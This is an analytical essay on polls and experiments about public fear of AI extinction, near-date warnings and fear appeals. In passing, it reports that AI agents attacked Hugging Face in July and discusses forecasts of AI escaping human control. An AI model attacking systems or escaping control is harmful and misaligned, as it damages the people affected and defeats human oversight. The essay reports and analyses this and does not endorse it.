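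Asayama and colleagues accept that a deadline creates urgency, and they credit this one with helping to start the youth climate movement. But they also expect it to do harm. A countdown suggests that disaster will strike suddenly when time runs out, whereas the damage from warming is mostly gradual. When the date passes and the world looks much the same, people may become cynical and stop believing climate scientists. Politicians under pressure may also try to extend the deadline instead of meeting it, for example by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth while emissions continue. The commentary argues these points without measuring trust before and after a deadline.

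At least one such deadline has passed. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy published an essay in *Nature*, "Three years to safeguard our climate", which said the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising after 2020. When the three years ended, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked, "Now what?"

That essay set a deadline for action. When people miss such a deadline, the warning may still be correct, and the danger is that they conclude it is too late to act. Coxon's date is for the disaster itself, so a 2031 without a disaster will make the warning look false. Asayama and colleagues call the cliff edge an illusion for the climate, but it may be real for AI if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that control could be lost suddenly and permanently.

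None of the best-known dates for an AI catastrophe has passed yet, so nobody can have measured how the public reacts when one does. The earliest is 2028, the five-year horizon that 8% of the chief executives in Yale's 2023 survey chose, and several more fall around 2030. Researchers could ask people now how much they trust AI scientists and what they think the 2030 warnings mean, then ask the same people again in 2031. Comparing those who remembered "a 10% chance" with those who remembered "by 2030" would show whether leaving out the probability reduces trust in the scientists.

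## How afraid is the public, and how soon does it expect the danger?

In September 2026, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A few months earlier, only 6% of voters had named AI as one of their top two issues. Both figures can be accurate because people can be concerned about a catastrophe but care more about prices or health care. They can also think a catastrophe possible without being concerned about it, or be concerned without being distressed, though news reports often call all of these attitudes "fear".

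In the middle of that month, three outlets described what seems to be the same poll in increasingly strong language. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. On the same day, Common Dreams described this as fear in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Two days later, Landymore (2026), who credits the poll to Politico, used the word "terrified" in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But people can see a moderate risk without being afraid of it.

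### How many people think it could happen?

How afraid the public seems depends on how strong a statement the pollster asks people to accept. In the September poll, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, based on a survey of 2,545 adults by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos from 9 to 13 October 2026. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the American magazine *The Argument* between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% called extinction from AI likely.

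An unlikely event can still be a high risk. Most people would call a 10% chance of everyone dying a high risk. Someone who agreed with Evan Hubinger's estimate of a little over 10% could therefore have chosen "high risk" in October and denied in June that extinction was likely.

If the 27% meant "likely" literally, they are far more pessimistic than AI researchers, whose median estimate in the 2023 survey was 5%. Many of the 27% probably didn't, since giving a pollster a gloomy answer has no consequences for the respondent.

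### How the question changes the answer

Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concludes from this that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk. That is a reasonable guess, but Quinnipiac asked about concern rather than belief, and the wording makes it easy to agree. "Could", "potentially" and "threaten" each soften the claim, so even someone who is sure humanity will survive might be somewhat concerned.

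YouGov, an online polling company, asks more bluntly how concerned people are that AI might bring about "the end of the human race". In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adults from 31 March to 2 April 2026, 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 45% in total. Comparing this with Quinnipiac's 73% does not show that concern rose by 28 points in under six months, because the questions differ, Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone, and YouGov let respondents answer "not sure", which 18% did.

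People don't always answer such questions consistently either. In another survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the figure for AI, but it was slightly lower. The gap is small enough to be chance, though people may also worry more about a named threat than an unnamed one.

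Roser compared five surveys of general opinion about AI to see how much the wording of the questions matters. The table shows four of them, including the latest figures from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Survey (2026) | Choice | Negative | In between | Positive |
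|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | More harm or more good in daily life | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| ABC News, October | Bad or good for society | 57% | Not offered | 42% |

More people were negative than positive in every survey, but the size of the gap depended heavily on whether the survey offered a middle answer. Gallup and Quinnipiac asked similar questions, but only Gallup offered one. Its positive share was 25 points lower than Quinnipiac's, and its negative share was 16 points lower. Mild optimists seem more likely than mild pessimists to choose a middle answer. A newspaper could therefore accurately report either that a third of Americans think AI does more good than harm or that hardly any do.

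Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random and left out panels that anyone can join. He cites a poll of one such open panel in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. YouGov uses the kind of panel that Roser excludes, so its figures on extinction are more reliable for tracking changes in concern than for measuring how many people are concerned, because a panel with a steady bias can still show a rise or a fall.

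Other common poll questions have little to do with extinction. In October 2026, 64% of Americans told the pollster AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Someone who expects an AI takeover would presumably agree, but so would an illustrator losing clients to AI.

### Why so few voters make it a priority

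In political science, an issue's salience is how high it ranks among the problems people care about. The salience of AI was very low in the poll for *The Argument*. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

Since 27% thought extinction likely, only about 2% of voters can have both thought so and ranked AI among their top two issues, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction. The other 4% who ranked AI that high make up about one in eighteen of the 73% who don't expect extinction. These fractions are approximate because the percentages are rounded. Still, believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to whether a voter treated it as a top issue.

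Respondents had only two choices, so a voter who left out extinction may still care about it. She may think no politician can prevent it, or expect it in two hundred years. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. He compares it to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the US ruling that protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that ending it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. If he is right, AI could become more important to voters very quickly after a disaster, or perhaps after a frightening enough news story. His poll came three months before Jacob Coxon's resignation.

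Extinction also ranks low among people's worries about AI. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 57% about a decline in human oversight and 45% about AI replacing human jobs, compared with 18% for the end of the human race. In the October poll that ABC News reported, more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%) than of extinction. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the September poll that Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others". Stuart Russell, who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, also ranks it below other AI harms for the next year or two.

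In an April 2023 YouGov poll, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did. When pollsters asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of extinction in the next hundred years, without giving them a list, only about 9% mentioned AI, while 58% mentioned climate change. People who tell pollsters they are concerned about extinction from AI may not have been thinking about it before they were asked.

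### How soon do people expect it?

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025), which reports a survey of 1,026 adults in Sweden between June and October 2024. The survey asked whether AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. Those who said it would then chose the period in which they expected this to happen.

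Two-thirds (66%) of respondents in Sweden said people would not lose control of AI. About 3% expected this to happen within five years (by 2029), 9.5% within ten years, and 11% only after more than twenty. So hardly anyone expected it as early as the American headlines of 2026 suggested. By contrast, 28% expected AI to cause a very large increase in unemployment within ten years.

Fors Connolly and colleagues label the 66% "never", but the question allowed only a yes or a no. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of AI escaping human control would honestly have answered no and been counted with people who find the idea absurd. The survey is a poor guide to how many people see a risk. Only a quarter of those invited took part, and people interested in AI may have been more willing to reply.

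Some of the answers also seem inconsistent. More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected AI to do every job as well as a human (28%), although a superintelligent machine could presumably do most jobs. Many had probably never considered these questions before and answered each one separately, though some may have doubted that AI could match humans in jobs such as nursing or the priesthood.

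American pollsters usually set the time period in their questions. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) asked about the next twenty years, and 40% expected a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* asked about the United States over the next decade, and 42% expected a negative effect and 17% a positive one. The shorter period seems to have made almost no difference, but the two questions also differ in other ways, and neither is about catastrophe.

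YouGov came closer to asking Americans about timing in its spring 2026 survey. It asked how AI compared with human professionals at a range of tasks, and how respondents expected it to compare in ten years. The table shows the share who thought AI was, or would be, somewhat or much better than the professionals.

| Task | Better now | Better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
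| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |

People expected AI to be barely better in 2036 than in 2026, except at medicine and a few other tasks such as driving. Some may have repeated their answers because the two lists looked alike. Yet in the same survey, 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so "eventually", which for many of them must mean more than ten years away.

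The biggest difference between the public and the people who give near dates may be how quickly they expect AI to improve. Hubinger and Coxon expect AI to improve itself very quickly, and a disaster by 2030 is hard to imagine without that. A reader who expects AI to be only slightly better at research in ten years can accept that it might destroy humanity one day and still find a date of 2030 ridiculous.

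### Did concern rise after 8 September 2026?

A pollster can measure the effect of the September warnings only by asking the same question before and after them. YouGov has the longest series on extinction, beginning with *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). Later figures come from YouGov in November 2023, MarketingProfs' report of the 2024 result, YouGov (2025) and the spring 2026 survey.

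| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The recent surveys each have a margin of error of about four points, so a change between two of them has to be at least five or six points to mean much. The fall after 2023 and the later recovery are both larger than that. Gallup found a similar fall and recovery in the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good, which was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in May 2026.

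In Pew's surveys, the share of respondents who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew changed the question's wording slightly after 2021, but the jump came later, in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

All three pollsters found about as much worry in the first half of 2026 as in 2023, although the dates in the best-known warnings were much closer. The April 2023 poll took place within two weeks of the open letter that Elon Musk and many researchers signed and of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*, neither of which gave a date for a catastrophe. People's concern may depend more on how much they have recently heard about the danger than on when it is supposed to arrive. National averages can't show whether this is true, because much else changed in those three years.

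Concern also differs by political affiliation. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. President Donald Trump had by then called the warnings a "hoax", which is unlikely to have made Republicans more worried.

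The political split may be recent. *What concerns people about AI?*, a report by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, found no link between politics and overall concern among 403 Americans in October 2025. He wrote that concern about AI "has not been politicized. Yet." The sample was small and came from a recruitment website, so the survey could have missed a modest difference.

The surveys taken soon after 8 September point to a rise in concern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes British opinion after that month's warnings. Both headlines are about AI in general. Quinnipiac's September figure of 73% for concern about human survival is hard to compare with its March figure of 80%, which measured concern about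 AI as a whole, so the lower number is not evidence of a fall.

Americans were probably more worried about AI in late September than in the spring, but it is much less clear how much of this was due to Coxon. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had already risen from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. AI agents had also attacked Hugging Face in July. The YouGov comparison of liberals and conservatives goes back to 2023, so it can't isolate a change in one month.

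### Do people feel anxious?

In its spring 2026 survey, YouGov asked people to choose from a list all the words that described how they felt about advances in AI. The most common choices were "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%). Fewer chose "scared" (23%) or "overwhelmed" (14%). Women were more likely than men to choose "scared" (27% to 19%) and "overwhelmed" (20% to 8%).

Young adults seem to dislike AI more than older adults do, without being more frightened of it. Similar shares of adults under 30 (20%) and over 65 (24%) said they were scared. But in October, 65% of people under 30 told the ABC pollsters that AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

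Worry about AI is also more often about society than about oneself. In Travis M.'s study, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Individually, 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. Quinnipiac found the same pattern in March, when 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs but only 30% of workers were concerned about their own. This difference makes sense for jobs, because most people will probably keep theirs, but not for extinction, which would include the person answering. If people still think of extinction as one more problem for society, they could be sincerely concerned about it but rarely feel afraid.

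None of these polls measures anxiety as a doctor would. The GAD-7, a standard questionnaire, asks how often in the past two weeks a person has been unable to stop worrying or has had trouble relaxing. Ticking "scared" on a list of feelings about technology is much weaker evidence of distress. GZERO Media (2026) reports on a poll by the firm Public First in at least fifteen countries, in which many respondents described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. That is much weaker evidence too, because people also use the word "anxiety" for things they rarely think about.

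Psychologists' questionnaires can come closer to measuring fear. *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano measured people's views of AI along with their personality, self-esteem and loneliness. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world."

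The headline appeared in March 2026, but Guingrich and Graziano collected their answers in June 2023, so those answers can't show how people felt about the later warnings. They recruited all 402 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One of the two groups chatted with an AI for at least ten minutes before answering. Still, the result does not conflict with the polls of the time. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 46% said they were concerned about extinction, also less than half.

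In the study, people who were lonelier or scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions, were less favourable about AI's large-scale impact. The study measured everything at about the same time, so it can't show whether unhappiness makes people judge AI more harshly or something else explains both. If people who are already anxious are also the most affected by extinction warnings, a headline about 2030 could distress a minority while barely changing the results of a national poll.

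## Does a nearer date make people more worried?

National polls can't isolate the effect of the date in a warning. To do that, researchers have to give randomly chosen groups the same warning with different years and compare their answers. Most people would probably expect the group with the nearest year to worry most.

### Why a near threat might feel more urgent

The usual psychological argument for that bet is Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, illustrate it with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about love and well-dressed people, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

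In this theory, an event feels psychologically distant if it is far off in time, happens far away, happens to people unlike oneself, or is unlikely. An AI takeover in 2100 is far off in time, and most readers would also call it unlikely.

*Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* describes a prediction that researchers who study climate campaigns have drawn from the theory. Bringing a threat closer should make people think about it more concretely, which should make them more likely to act. If this also holds for AI, a warning about 2030 should worry people more than the same warning about 2060.

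Thinking about a threat more concretely doesn't necessarily make people more worried. A reader who tries to picture in detail how AI could kill everyone by 2030 may become frightened, or she may worry less because she can't picture it.

### How the theory has fared

In 1998 Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday things, either tomorrow or next year, and to choose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. For locking a door, the choices were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions. The two groups' averages differed by 0.92 standard deviations (the effect size, d), so a random person from the next-year group would choose more of the abstract descriptions than a random person from the tomorrow group about 74% of the time.

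Calderon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,941 people, as part of a project involving 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. The effect shrank to 0.08. On average, people chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow, so the 74% fell to about 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The project also tested the theory's other kinds of distance on different participants, 11,775 people in all:

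- Place made almost no difference (0.04).
- Likelihood made almost none either (0.03). Participants imagined helping a friend who would move house only if she got a new job, and read that her chance of getting it was either 95% or 5%. This result matters for AI because warnings differ in their probabilities as well as their dates.
- Imagining a person unlike oneself had the opposite effect to the predicted one (−0.27). This disappeared once the researchers allowed for the fact that the abstract descriptions also sounded more positive.

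*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published reply defending the theory, argues that the project included many inattentive participants and people answering in a language that was not their own, and that it used translations that changed the meaning. It also presents a new experiment in which temporal distance did have an effect. Calderon and colleagues' results weaken some of these objections. They had already tried removing the 632 people who couldn't remember what period they had been asked to imagine, and the estimate stayed at 0.08, although the margin of error then included zero. They also found no sign that the effect varied with the language of the study.

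*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a SIPS conference on improving psychological research, describes a separate project that repeated 20 randomly selected studies of the theory with samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Nineteen failed to replicate, which makes it harder to attribute such failures to one team's methods.

The small size of the early studies probably explains much of the difference. The typical one had 70 participants, while an experiment needs about 4,900 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 standard deviations. With 70 participants, a result is statistically significant only if the measured effect reaches nearly half a standard deviation. If researchers mostly publish significant results, the published effects will be far too large.

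These experiments measured how abstractly people described painting a room or locking a door, and none measured fear. People could still worry more about a near catastrophe for other reasons, such as expecting to be alive when it happens. The failed replications remove the best-known theoretical reason to expect the effect, but they don't show that near and far dates are equally frightening.

### An experiment with three dates

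Two political scientists, Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University, directly tested the effect of dates for AI in an experiment about job loss. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Depending on the group, the text said "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group, the control, received no date.

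Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including retraining, limits on automation and universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for policies to deal with it, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (UC Merced, 2025). Taken together, the three groups that read a warning were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of those policies.

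UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only 2060 significantly raised worry when the researchers looked at each date separately. This is odd if people worry mainly about themselves, because a 40-year-old participant would be 76 in 2060 and probably retired.

The university's press release is inconsistent about near dates. It says that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs, but also that people told that breakthroughs were imminent "were not significantly more alarmed" than those given distant dates. Both could be true if the groups given near dates gave slightly more worried answers and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The abstract is more reliable because Menon and Zhang wrote it themselves, and it does not support the idea that near dates are more frightening.

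The results also don't establish that a warning about 2060 is more frightening than one about 2026. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 610 people, and a difference between two groups had to reach about 0.11 standard deviations to count as significant. If the 2060 warning raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 warning raised it by 0.09, only the first effect would be significant, even though the gap of 0.04 between them could easily be chance. And with three comparisons, at least one would look significant more than one time in ten even if no date had any effect.

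With groups of that size, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations or more between two dates. From the null results, Menon and Zhang can therefore rule out a large effect of the date on worry about jobs with some confidence, but not a small one.

An earlier American survey had a similar result. In 2018 researchers asked whether "automation and AI will create more jobs than they will eliminate", and randomly added a period of 10, 20 or 50 years, or no period. GovAI's *Trend across time* reports no significant differences in the answers across these versions. This surprised the researchers, who thought people would expect AI to destroy more jobs as it took over more tasks. They suggested that people may expect a turbulent decade, after which institutions adapt. The question was about people's expectations, not their feelings, so it is only indirect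 evidence about worry.

### What happened when climate campaigners tried it

Climate change researchers have studied this question for longer. A common explanation for slow action has been that people think climate change will happen far away and long after their own time. Some studies found that people who felt closer to climate change were also more engaged with it.

A correlation like that does not show that closeness causes concern. Someone who already worries about the climate probably reads more about it, and may come to see it as near for that reason. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires on the Pacific Crest Trail in the western United States, notes in its review of earlier work that much of the evidence for reducing distance is correlational, and that there is little evidence that doing so works on its own.

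One climate experiment had a design close to Menon and Zhang's. Rickard, Yang and Schuldt (2016), in *Here and now, there and then*, told participants in the United States and Singapore about the "departure date" of either New York City or Singapore, after which the city's climate will be unlike anything in its recorded past. They varied how soon the change would come. The effect on support for climate policy depended on people's politics, and both time and place mattered for American conservatives. An average across all participants could hide an effect like this, and that could now happen with AI because liberals have become much more concerned about extinction than conservatives.

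A nearer date may not make a problem feel nearer. *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail* reports that messages presenting climate change as closer in time had inconsistent effects on how distant people felt it was. Most people can feel the difference between tomorrow and next year, as participants in the large replication did, but the difference between 2030 and 2060 may be harder to feel.

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) challenges the old explanation most directly. The review found that most people already see climate change as happening now and close by, which means many campaigns have been trying to fix a problem their audience doesn't have. People who see climate change as distant don't necessarily do less about it, and making it seem closer doesn't reliably lead them to do more.

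AI differs from climate change in that most people do not think an AI takeover is happening now. In the 2024 Swedish survey, only about 3% expected AI to escape human control within five years. Warnings about AI can therefore make the threat seem closer by far more than warnings about climate change can, and a near date could in principle change more minds. But people can see a flood or a heatwave and have never seen an AI takeover, so they have less reason to believe a date for one.

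### Three possible explanations

Menon and Zhang's results could mean that people don't believe near dates, that they had already made up their minds, or that they hardly noticed the year. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Effect of the dates | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | A near date can cause less worry than a distant one | Near dates work better when people trust the source |
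| Fixed beliefs | No date changes worry | Even a trusted source makes little difference |
| Inattention | Every date raises worry by about the same amount | People who remember the year react to it more |

The press release suggests that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more believable than claims of imminent disruption. A nearer date could therefore alarm believers more but convince fewer readers. For example, if 60% of readers believed a warning about 2060 and 20% believed one about 2026, and believers worried twice as much about the nearer date, average worry would be 0.6 for 2060 (0.6 × 1) and 0.4 for 2026 (0.2 × 2).

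Polls give mixed support to this idea. Americans in YouGov's spring 2026 survey expected slow progress, which fits it. But *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, the median American guess was that AGI would arrive in two years and superintelligence in five. People with those expectations would not have found a date of 2026 absurd.

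The 2023 guesses may not mean much, though. The same respondents expected AGI in two years but "human-level AI" in five, although the two terms mean nearly the same thing. Many people probably pick a number only because a pollster asks for one. People can also expect AGI by 2026 without believing that it will replace nurses that year.

Menon and Zhang write that "Americans' beliefs about automation risks are stubborn". The warnings gave a year for the job losses, but did not meaningfully change when participants expected them to occur. Similarly, Zhang's *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) reports three earlier experiments in which making people aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

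Information can change how worried people are about automation, however. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave randomly chosen Americans and Germans scientific findings about the likely effects on jobs, and the recipients' concerns fell. Their responses depended on their prior beliefs. The dates could have had a similar effect. A warning about 2060 might reassure someone who had expected to lose her job in 2028 and alarm someone who had never thought about it. If these reactions roughly cancelled out, average worry would hardly change even though individuals' worry did.

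Policy views can change. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found that workers' estimates of their own chance of losing a job to automation affect which policies they prefer. If that is right, Menon and Zhang's texts probably failed to change policy views because they barely changed those personal estimates. A nurse who reads that AI will transform many professions by 2030 still doesn't know whether it will replace her.

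Participants may have noticed that AI threatened jobs but paid little attention to when. This would explain why the three warnings together raised concern while the nearer dates had no extra effect. In the replication of Liberman and Trope's experiment, every activity came with the words "tomorrow" or "next year", yet more than a fifth of participants later answered incorrectly when asked which they had seen. Leaving those people out did not make the effect any larger, so inattention cannot explain everything.

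Of the three explanations, inattention fits the overall pattern best. If beliefs were completely fixed, the warnings should not have raised concern at all. Credibility would explain a difference between 2060 and the nearer dates, but that difference may not be real. A milder form of the credibility explanation could still be true along with inattention, since a reader can dismiss a warning as hype without remembering the year in it.

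### Would extinction be different?

Worry about losing a job is a poor proxy for worry about extinction. Retired people have no job to lose, but extinction would kill everyone alive at the time. The date of extinction also matters more to each person than the date of a job loss. Someone who is 40 in 2026 might expect to live another 40 years or so. Dying in a catastrophe in 2030 would take nearly all of those years, while dying in one in 2060 would take only a few. A person who believed both warnings equally and thought only of herself should therefore worry much more about 2030. Parents might care less about the difference, because their children could still be alive in 2060.

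On the other hand, people have more reason to doubt a warning that everyone will die in four years than a warning about job losses, since nearly everybody knows of someone who has lost a job to a machine. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written partly by AI campaigners, argues that extinction stories give people nothing to connect with their own lives, and that people avoid thinking about death. If so, changing the year from 2060 to 2030 would leave extinction just as hard to imagine.

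Participants in the experiment read one short text in March 2024, more than two years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned. By the autumn of 2026, many Americans had seen repeated headlines warning of danger from AI by the end of the decade, and employees of a leading AI company had publicly supported the warning. If people had been ignoring near dates because they didn't believe them, those dates may worry them more now. If they don't pay attention to years, the repeated headlines may have made the danger more familiar without making 2030 more frightening than 2060.

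Some studies of AI warnings do not vary the date. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, for example, tested whether apocalyptic warnings make people forget about AI's present harms, according to the University of Zurich. Researchers testing extinction dates would also have to decide what to keep constant. They could compare "a 10% chance within 10 years" with "a 10% chance within 100 years". Both warnings give the same probability, but the yearly risk is about ten times higher in the first, so even a calm reader should find it worse.

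To keep the yearly risk constant instead, the researcher would have to compare a 10% chance within 10 years with a chance of about 65% within 100. Readers who look mainly at the percentage would then find the distant warning more alarming. Using both pairs would show whether people respond to the date, the percentage or the yearly risk the two imply.

The wording of the date may matter too. "By 2030" and "in the next four years" refer to nearly the same period, but with the second, readers don't have to work out how much time is left. London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* describes experiments that compared the two wordings in climate messages.

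Participants should also say whether they believe the forecast, and later try to recall the year. Otherwise, a null result could again reflect either disbelief or inattention. The experiment would also need almost 5,000 people to detect a difference in worry as small as 0.08 standard deviations between just two versions.

Near dates might also increase public worry by leading editors and social media users to spread a warning more widely. Even a very good experiment would miss this effect, because researchers make sure that equal numbers of people read each warning. Menon and Zhang found that concern rose somewhat after people read a warning with any date. If warnings about 2030 get more headlines than warnings about 2060, they could make the country as a whole more worried, even if each reader would have reacted the same way to either year.

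## Do catastrophe warnings win support for precautions?

People who warn about extinction usually want precautions taken. Jacob Coxon suggested a temporary ban on making AI models more capable, and Roman Yampolskiy advises against building superintelligence at all. But worrying people doesn't always make them support such measures. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, warnings about job losses raised concern but did not increase support for policies.

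### How frightening messages are supposed to work

A fear appeal is a message, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by presenting a threat. One of the most widely used theories of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, a reader makes two judgements, one after the other.

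A reader of a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems minor or unlikely, she stops paying attention. If it frightens her, she then judges efficacy, which means whether the recommended action would work and whether she can take it. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative Fear Appeals*, a trial of messages about heavy drinking, describes the two possible results. If she thinks she can avert the threat, she tries to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. If she thinks she can't, she tries to control her fear instead, and may resist the message or avoid the subject.

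Warnings about AI only partly fit this model. The threat could hardly be worse and it affects everyone, but people have reason to doubt the efficacy of the precautions they can take. Unlike a tetanus vaccine, which protects whoever gets it, a petition against superintelligence protects a signer only if enough other people sign, governments act and rival countries agree. A person may find signing easy and still think it pointless. Coxon's thread gave readers little encouragement, since he doubted that anyone was on course to prevent a global race. If Witte is right, many people will respond to such a warning by deciding that it must be exaggerated.

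### What decades of experiments found

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested this theory and several others in a meta-analysis, which pooled results from 248 samples with 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a milder message or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

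| Fear appeals | Average effect |
|---|---|
| All | 0.29 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 |
| Without one | 0.21 |
| Recommending a single action | 0.43 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 |

An effect of 0.29 is modest. If we picked one person at random who saw the fear appeal and one who didn't, the person who saw it would be closer to what the message recommended about 58% of the time.

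Fear appeals without efficacy messages still worked, though only about half as well as those with them, so Witte and a colleague had overstated the case when they wrote that fear appeals work only with such messages. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded of fear appeals that "there are no identified circumstances under which they backfire", but that conclusion is about average effects. The effects varied between studies by far more than chance can explain, and in some samples the frightened group moved in the opposite direction from the one intended.

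They also found that, across 21 samples, very frightening messages had no more effect on average than moderately frightening ones (−0.05, with a wide margin of error). A campaigner may therefore gain nothing by replacing "millions could die" with "everyone could die". Mentioning death made no reliable difference either.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people to see how two kinds of information alter the effect of fear appeals on intentions and behaviour. Messages that told people the remedy works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't. Telling people they could carry out the remedy made almost no difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without). If the same is true of AI, a campaigner should spend less time explaining how easy it is to write to a senator and more time explaining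 why a treaty would work. However, researchers have rarely tested the two kinds of information separately within one experiment, so other differences between the messages could explain the result.

Most of this evidence is about health, where one person can usually carry out the remedy alone. In the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, which are more like AI, Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.06, against 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues had also sorted their studies by topic and found no reliable differences, so the low figure may partly reflect which studies were in the group. Still, the figure is a good reason not to assume that a warning about AI will work as well as a warning about smoking.

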